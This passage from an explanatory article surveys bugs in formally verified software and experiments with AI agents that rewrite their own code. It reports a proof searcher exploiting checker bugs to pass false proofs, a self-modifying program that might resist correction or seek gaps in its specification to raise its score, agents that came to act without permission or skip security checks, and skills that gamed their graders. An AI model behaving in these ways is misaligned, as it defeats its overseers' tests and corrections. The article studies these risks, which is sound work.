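| Verified protocols | 0 | None |
| Specification | 2 | A check in Chapar tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool treated a crash of the prover as success |
| Code connecting the verified part to its surroundings | 11 | Chapar assumed that the network never lost or duplicated messages |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. In this classification, that code includes the programmers' assumptions about the environment, such as how the network and the disk would behave. Verdi, for instance, treated whatever one call to the operating system returned as a client's entire request, but sometimes only part of the request had arrived.

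Three other bugs in Verdi appeared when a server had fallen behind and needed an update. When the server had missed about 200 requests, the update was too large for its buffer and crashed the server. When it had missed about 2,500, the leading server failed to send the update and stopped answering clients. After these two bugs were fixed, Fonseca and colleagues found a third, in which the leading server ran out of stack memory, which holds unfinished function calls, when the other server had missed more than 500,000 requests. The function responsible came from verified code, but its proof covered the result it returned and not the memory it used.

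The IronFleet program discarded duplicate requests, as many applications expect, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a specification bug, because their definition of correctness did not include the feature. In a self-modifying program, a rewrite could likewise remove a feature that the specification omits, and no proof would fail.

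The failure of IronFleet's build tool is the most worrying case for a program that relies on proofs to approve rewrites. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output after a line reporting no errors, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. IronFleet's developers had also packaged the prover with incompatible libraries, which made it crash. Together, these mistakes caused the tool to approve any program, even one that asserted a contradiction, although the part that reasons about proofs was not at fault.

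Verification still seems to have made the protocols more reliable. Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified distributed systems, and 12 were protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the bug totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. A verified part can violate its proved property only if its code contains an error and another error, in the specification or tools, hides it.

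### Testing a verified compiler

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, provide a more direct comparison. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the study covered 11 compilers, and 11 of the bugs were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

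*A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the study's finding that CompCert had none of the middle-end bugs found in all the other compilers. The middle end transforms a program after the compiler reads it and before the compiler produces machine code. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the testers could not find any mistranslations in CompCert's development version. As in the distributed systems, the proof appears to have prevented a whole class of errors, but not every bug in the complete product.

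### Verified code written by AI

AI can also write a program and the proof that it is correct. One example is lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes how Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built lean-zip with the AI coding agent Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April. The library's main theorem is that compressing any input smaller than 1 gibibyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data.

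*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) tested the library by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In 105 million executions, the tests found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did find two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. The other was in an unverified part of the library and could let an attacker stop the program from working.

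The main theorem is also a weak specification. A program that "compressed" data by leaving it unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the library did not compress itself, which are the files an attacker would send. If an AI rewrote the library to satisfy only this theorem, it could make the library useless and the theorem would still hold.

### Bugs in the checker itself

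*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) showed that a malicious program running inside Lean could make Lean's kernel, the small component that checks every proof, accept a proof of 0 = 1. The kernel failed to check one part of certain type definitions. The forged proof used no added axioms and passed with full checking switched on.

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, described a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Because of the bug, Lean accepted a tiny fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's genuine formal proof of the theorem is 13 million lines long. A patched version of Lean was available when the report appeared.

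Such a bug does not invalidate genuine proofs, and people writing honest proofs may never find it. An automatic searcher is more likely to find it because it tries anything the checker might accept. If it favors short proofs, it may find a short false proof that exploits the bug long before it finds a genuine proof of millions of lines. It could then approve a rewrite that makes the bug permanent.

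Forging a proof would be harder if several independently written kernels checked it, because it would have to pass all of them. Lean (2026) lists four such kernels, written in three programming languages. The kernels might still share a mistake if their developers misunderstood the logic in the same way, and a program that could edit the rule requiring the kernels to agree could remove the protection.

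### Does each layer add new assumptions?

Milawa's higher levels added no new assumptions, because each new checker did the same job in the same environment. Verifying the layers below the kernel meant that Davis and Myreen no longer had to trust an ordinary Lisp system, whose source code can run to tens of megabytes, but had to trust HOL4 and a model of the processor instead. This was probably a good exchange, since the model covers only a small set of instructions and they could test it against real hardware.

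In the distributed systems, each connection to something outside the proof added assumptions. Network code required assumptions about lost messages, and recovery code required assumptions about what a disk contains after a crash. Verification also depended on a chain of tools. IronFleet's build tool called a verifier, which called a second verifier, which called a prover, and an error message could be lost between any two of them.

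The number of rewrites is therefore a poor measure of how many premises a chain adds. One rewrite that connects the program to a new kind of sensor may add more premises than a thousand that only speed up calculations inside a verified boundary, which may add none. A rewrite can also make an old assumption matter more. Verdi's limit on stack memory was harmless until a server fell half a million requests behind, and a faster version could reach that point sooner.

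### Why this record gives no failure rate for chains

The probability argument depends on the risk of a fatal error in each rewrite. Fonseca and colleagues instead counted bugs in finished systems, and found about five per system. That number depends on how long they looked, and it includes both bugs that would stop a server and bugs that would only weaken a guarantee. The count also does not show how faults would combine over many rewrites. A thousand successive versions that use the same faulty runtime share one fault, but they may have thousands if each version writes its own connecting code.

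Milawa is a real but short chain of ten successful replacements. If these were the only evidence, the chance that the next 1,000 replacements would all succeed would be about 1 percent by Laplace's rule. The proof about the switch command gives reason to expect better, because it applies to every future replacement as long as its assumptions hold.

In these cases, people outside the system also found the faults and decided whether to repair them. IronFleet's developers, for instance, only added a comment about the gap in their specification, but they could have corrected it, because the software could not prevent it. A self-modifying program might resist such a correction, and it might also look for gaps in its specification that raise its score.

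## Experiments with AI agents that rewrite their own code

AI agents that rewrite their own code keep a change if it does well on tests or passes a statistical check, without proving that it is beneficial. Experiments with these agents therefore offer only an analogy for how proved rewrites inherit errors, in which an outdated test result resembles a false axiom and a test that misses faults resembles a lax proof checker. Unlike the theorems, the experiments track actual errors in working software, in some cases over 100 edits.

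### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code and tests each new version on programming tasks. Its designers kept the original Gödel machine's aim of beneficial self-modification but dropped the proofs, because they thought it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that a proof can be about probabilities, so uncertainty alone does not rule out proofs. The hard part is writing a formal model of a complex learning system and then finding a proof about it.

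Agents that rewrite their own code without proofs accept some bad edits. The 2024 Gödel Agent paper reports on 100 runs of a language-model agent that edits its own code as it runs. Of these runs, 4 percent terminated unexpectedly, 92 percent had temporary drops in performance, and 14 percent ended with worse performance than they began with.

The Darwin Gödel Machine protects itself by keeping old versions in an archive:

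1. It picks a parent from the archive, favoring versions with high scores and few children.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 tasks, and more if it does well enough. Successful versions join the archive.

The best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analyzed the public logs and found that a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, and that the average gain was only 1.1 percentage points. In a run without the archive, where each working version replaced its parent, the best score in 80 attempts was only 23.3 percent.

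Selection may explain most of the difference. He simulated the search with edits whose true effects averaged zero but varied as much as those of the real edits, and the best score typically reached 51 percent. The simulation uses settings from the same logs, so it shows that selection could be enough, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

In the run without selection, repairs and breakages roughly canceled out, and the score stayed nearly flat. With the archive, the agent could abandon a damaged version and continue from an older one, which a Gödel machine cannot do once it has overwritten its old code.

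The reason for an edit also predicted little about its effect. Of the 145 edits that He could check, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them. About 16 would have done so if the choice of failure shown to the language model had made no difference. A proof, by contrast, directly links the reason for a change to its expected benefit.

Choosing versions by their scores also favors those that scored well by chance. In the main run, when one parent scored 10 points higher than another, its children scored only about 6.5 points higher on average than the other's. Part of the parent's lead was probably due to chance, since each version was tested only once.

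### One error allowance for a whole run

Wu and colleagues designed Statistical Gödel Machines to keep luck from deciding which changes survive. Before a run starts, the designers choose δ, the highest acceptable probability that the program will ever adopt a change that is no improvement. The program then divides δ among all its tests, and test number k receives the allowance

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

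Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the allowances add up to δ · (1 − ½ + ½ − ⅓ + ⅓ − …), which never exceeds δ. The probability of at least one wrong acceptance is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it also stays below δ however long the run lasts, even if the tests are not independent. With a constant 0.05 chance of error per test, the probability would reach 0.87 after 40 independent tests of worthless changes.

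In its simplest form, one of the tests works like a series of bets:

1. The program freezes the current version and the candidate, and sets aside the allowance α_k.
2. It draws fresh test cases. For each one, X is the candidate's score minus the current version's score, a number between −1 and 1.
3. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λX after each case, where λ is a fraction chosen in advance.
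4. It adopts the candidate if the stake reaches 1/α_k.

If the candidate is no better, the stake is not expected to grow. The stake is therefore a supermartingale, the kind of process that Steinhardt suggested for controlling risk over many rewrites, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α_k is at most α_k. With δ = 0.05, the stake has to reach 40 in the first test and 2,200 in the tenth.

Later tests therefore need more evidence, but the requirement grows slowly. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases that is enough for a simpler test of fixed size. The table applies it to a candidate that is truly 5 percentage points better and should have a 90 percent chance of passing:

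| Test number | Error allowance | Total allowance used | Cases that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.045 | 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0495 | 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.04995 | 25,200 |

The thousandth test needs less than three times as many cases as the first, although its error allowance is 500,000 times smaller. But Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence available to each test has a certain kind of fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, even in an endless run. The program will then eventually stop improving unless it gathers more evidence.

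The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The test cases for each candidate are fresh samples from the distribution that matters.
- The program counts every test it opens, including those that fail or break off.
- The version it installs is exactly the one it tested.
- No candidate can change the scoring, the test data, the acceptance rule or the record of how much allowance remains.

If the objective also stays the same, the true score never falls during the run, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee for every later version depends on the protected part of the program, much as Milawa's depends on its original checker. Milawa has an approved way to replace its checker, but this program has none for its protected part, so changing that part would require a new argument.

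### Wrong acceptances against missed improvements

Wu and colleagues measured how much extra computation this protection requires. In one experiment, a program adjusted how finely it divided an interval when calculating integrals, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program relied on a quick check of eight cases, 76.5 percent of the runs included at least one wrong acceptance. With the shrinking allowance, none did, and the average final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. When the integrals had to be more precise, the quick check produced no wrong acceptances and the same final score with fewer comparisons.

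A constant allowance of 0.05 per test also led to no errors in that experiment. In simulations with noisier results, the constant allowance led to a wrong acceptance in 3.35 to 3.95 percent of runs, and the shrinking allowance did so in 0.15 to 0.20 percent. But the shrinking allowance gave lower final scores and needed more comparisons in all four settings. In one of them, it accepted an average of 5.03 real improvements per run, compared with 5.36 for the constant allowance.

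In these simulations, almost all the wrong acceptances that the shrinking allowance prevented were changes with no effect, so it rejected real improvements mainly to avoid accepting harmless changes. The constant allowance worked better for these short runs, but the shrinking one is more useful when a run may go on indefinitely and a single bad change could be serious.

In a trial with a real image classifier, the program accepted one change, which raised accuracy on held-out images from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. The next candidate scored 0.43 points higher during development, but the advantage disappeared on new samples, and the program rejected it. Two decisions are too few to test a guarantee about long runs. The revised paper no longer counts several results from the original 2025 version as certified improvements, because the published evidence did not support that label.

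The allowance covers only errors due to chance in the test results. It does not cover a wrong evaluation objective, such as the timed score in Moser and colleagues' ten-task example, test data that have leaked into development, an altered scoring program, or changes in the world since the test. The test also compares averages, so a change that usually helps but occasionally causes a disaster may pass.

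### When a tested assumption stops being true

A program that passes every test can become unsafe later if its surroundings change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that must check permission before actions such as using a tool or publishing something for a user. The first version of each program was correct. In every generation, a language model wrote two revisions, usually to make the program run more efficiently, and a selection rule decided which version would run next. The language model stayed the same.

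One way to save money was to remember that permission had been given and check again only when the permission's version number changed. This assumed that permission could not end without a change in that number, which was true when the tests approved the method. After four generations, the researchers introduced a new rule that made the assumption false.

Three language models had each produced 24 chains of revisions. In 22 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 24 chains, the current program now acted without permission. The original programs all still worked because they checked permission every time.

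The researchers updated the tests at once, but some selection rules went on using the old scores. The table shows the state of all 72 chains six generations later:

| What had to pass the new tests | Unsafe programs | Fully correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 32 |
| Only the version being edited | 22 | 32 |
| Only the version being run | 0 | 72 |
| Both | 0 | 72 |

With the old scores, the number of unsafe programs stayed at 22 in all six generations. This is the constant pattern, but it was hardly reassuring, because the programs kept taking unauthorized actions.

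Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in 48 runs that used search software from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. The selection rule treated old scores as current, which kept 22 unsafe programs in place through 100 edits, even though every affected archive contained a correct version. Retesting the archive was enough to replace them with correct programs before the language model wrote any new code. An archive therefore helps a program recover only if the archived scores are up to date.

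### What led to recovery

Even with current tests, a failure continues if the program has no safe alternative to switch to. In another experiment, the researchers gave each of 42 faulty programs two proposed repairs. In some cases, both repairs and the program already running failed the tests. A rule that kept the running program left all of these cases unsafe, while a rule that returned to the original version made them all safe. This follows almost directly from the two rules, but the first is easy to adopt by accident because rejecting every change sounds cautious.

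The choice of which version to edit also affected safety. Starting from the same 42 faulty programs, Zhang and colleagues had language models edit either the latest version or the original for six generations. Editing the latest version left 14 programs unsafe, compared with one when the models edited the original. The advantage varied widely, and one of the three models repaired its programs equally well either way. Returning to the original avoids inheriting mistakes from earlier edits, which is much the same reason Milawa compares each new checker with Level 1.

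These precautions did not prevent useful improvements. In a longer study with 12 generations and four kinds of task, programs that had to pass all the tests from the start ended fully correct and cost over 43 percent less to run than the originals. So did programs that could fall back on an earlier version that passed the current tests. The savings do not account for the cost of testing, which may exceed them if a program runs only a few times.

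The quality of the tests limits how well the remedies work. After the archives had been rescored, all 48 programs passed the standard tests, but 3 were still unsafe on independently written tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey, reports that the existing tests for one coding agent rejected only 25.3 percent of revisions that changed its behavior. A test suite built by automated search rejected 59.9 percent, but also wrongly rejected 4.0 percent of revisions that did not change the agent's behavior.

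Returning to the original also requires that the original still be correct. When a different rule change made every stored version fail, the only safe option was to pause until the language model produced a version that passed.

An inherited error can also outlast its cause. The same survey describes a 2026 experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that can edit both its code and its method of improvement. The training tasks encouraged the agent to skip a security check on websites, and it added a standing instruction to do so. Because its successors inherited this instruction, they kept writing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

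### When agents change their own measure of success

In Statistical Gödel Machines, the program cannot change the scoring method. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that develops its scoring method and its skills together, for tasks where no reliable measure exists at the start. The scoring method combines small programs that each look for one kind of flaw. Ten reference examples anchor it, and an outside check uses other examples that the agent never sees.

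*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* reports that when the researchers removed the protections that tied the scoring method to its anchor, the method passed almost every written report, while the score for the agent's skills went up. The method's error grew until it could no longer detect bad work, and so could not be used to correct that error. The result does not show whether the error grew additively or multiplicatively.

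With the anchor in place, the agent improved 88 to 110 percent as much as it did with an accurate measure or the best available scoring guide. Some skills still came to exploit the scoring of reports. An independent judge detected this, and adding one more flaw detector from outside the loop fixed it. Another judge then rated the new reports above the original ones in 77 percent of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

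*SAHOO*, whose theory allows drift to grow linearly, also measures drift over repeated updates. A language model revised its answers to 189 tasks in up to 20 cycles, using feedback on the previous answer. It did not rewrite its code, so the experiment is a weaker analogy than the others. An index measured how far each answer had drifted from the first in meaning, wording, format and statistical distribution. It rose at first, then leveled off after three to five cycles, at about 0.35 for programming and mathematics and 0.38 to 0.40 for questions about facts.

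The experiment gives only limited evidence that drift stops growing. A run stopped if the index passed its alarm threshold of 0.44, so the worst cases could not continue to drift. The index also counts helpful corrections as drift, because a corrected answer has to differ from a wrong one. And it can miss important errors. On the factual questions, the average index stayed below the threshold, but the answers broke the experiment's rules 170 times, including 91 fabrications.

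The paper's figures for the share of tasks that settled down also conflict: 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another. The experiment had no comparison group without monitoring, so it cannot show whether the safeguards kept the drift flat or the drift would have leveled off anyway.
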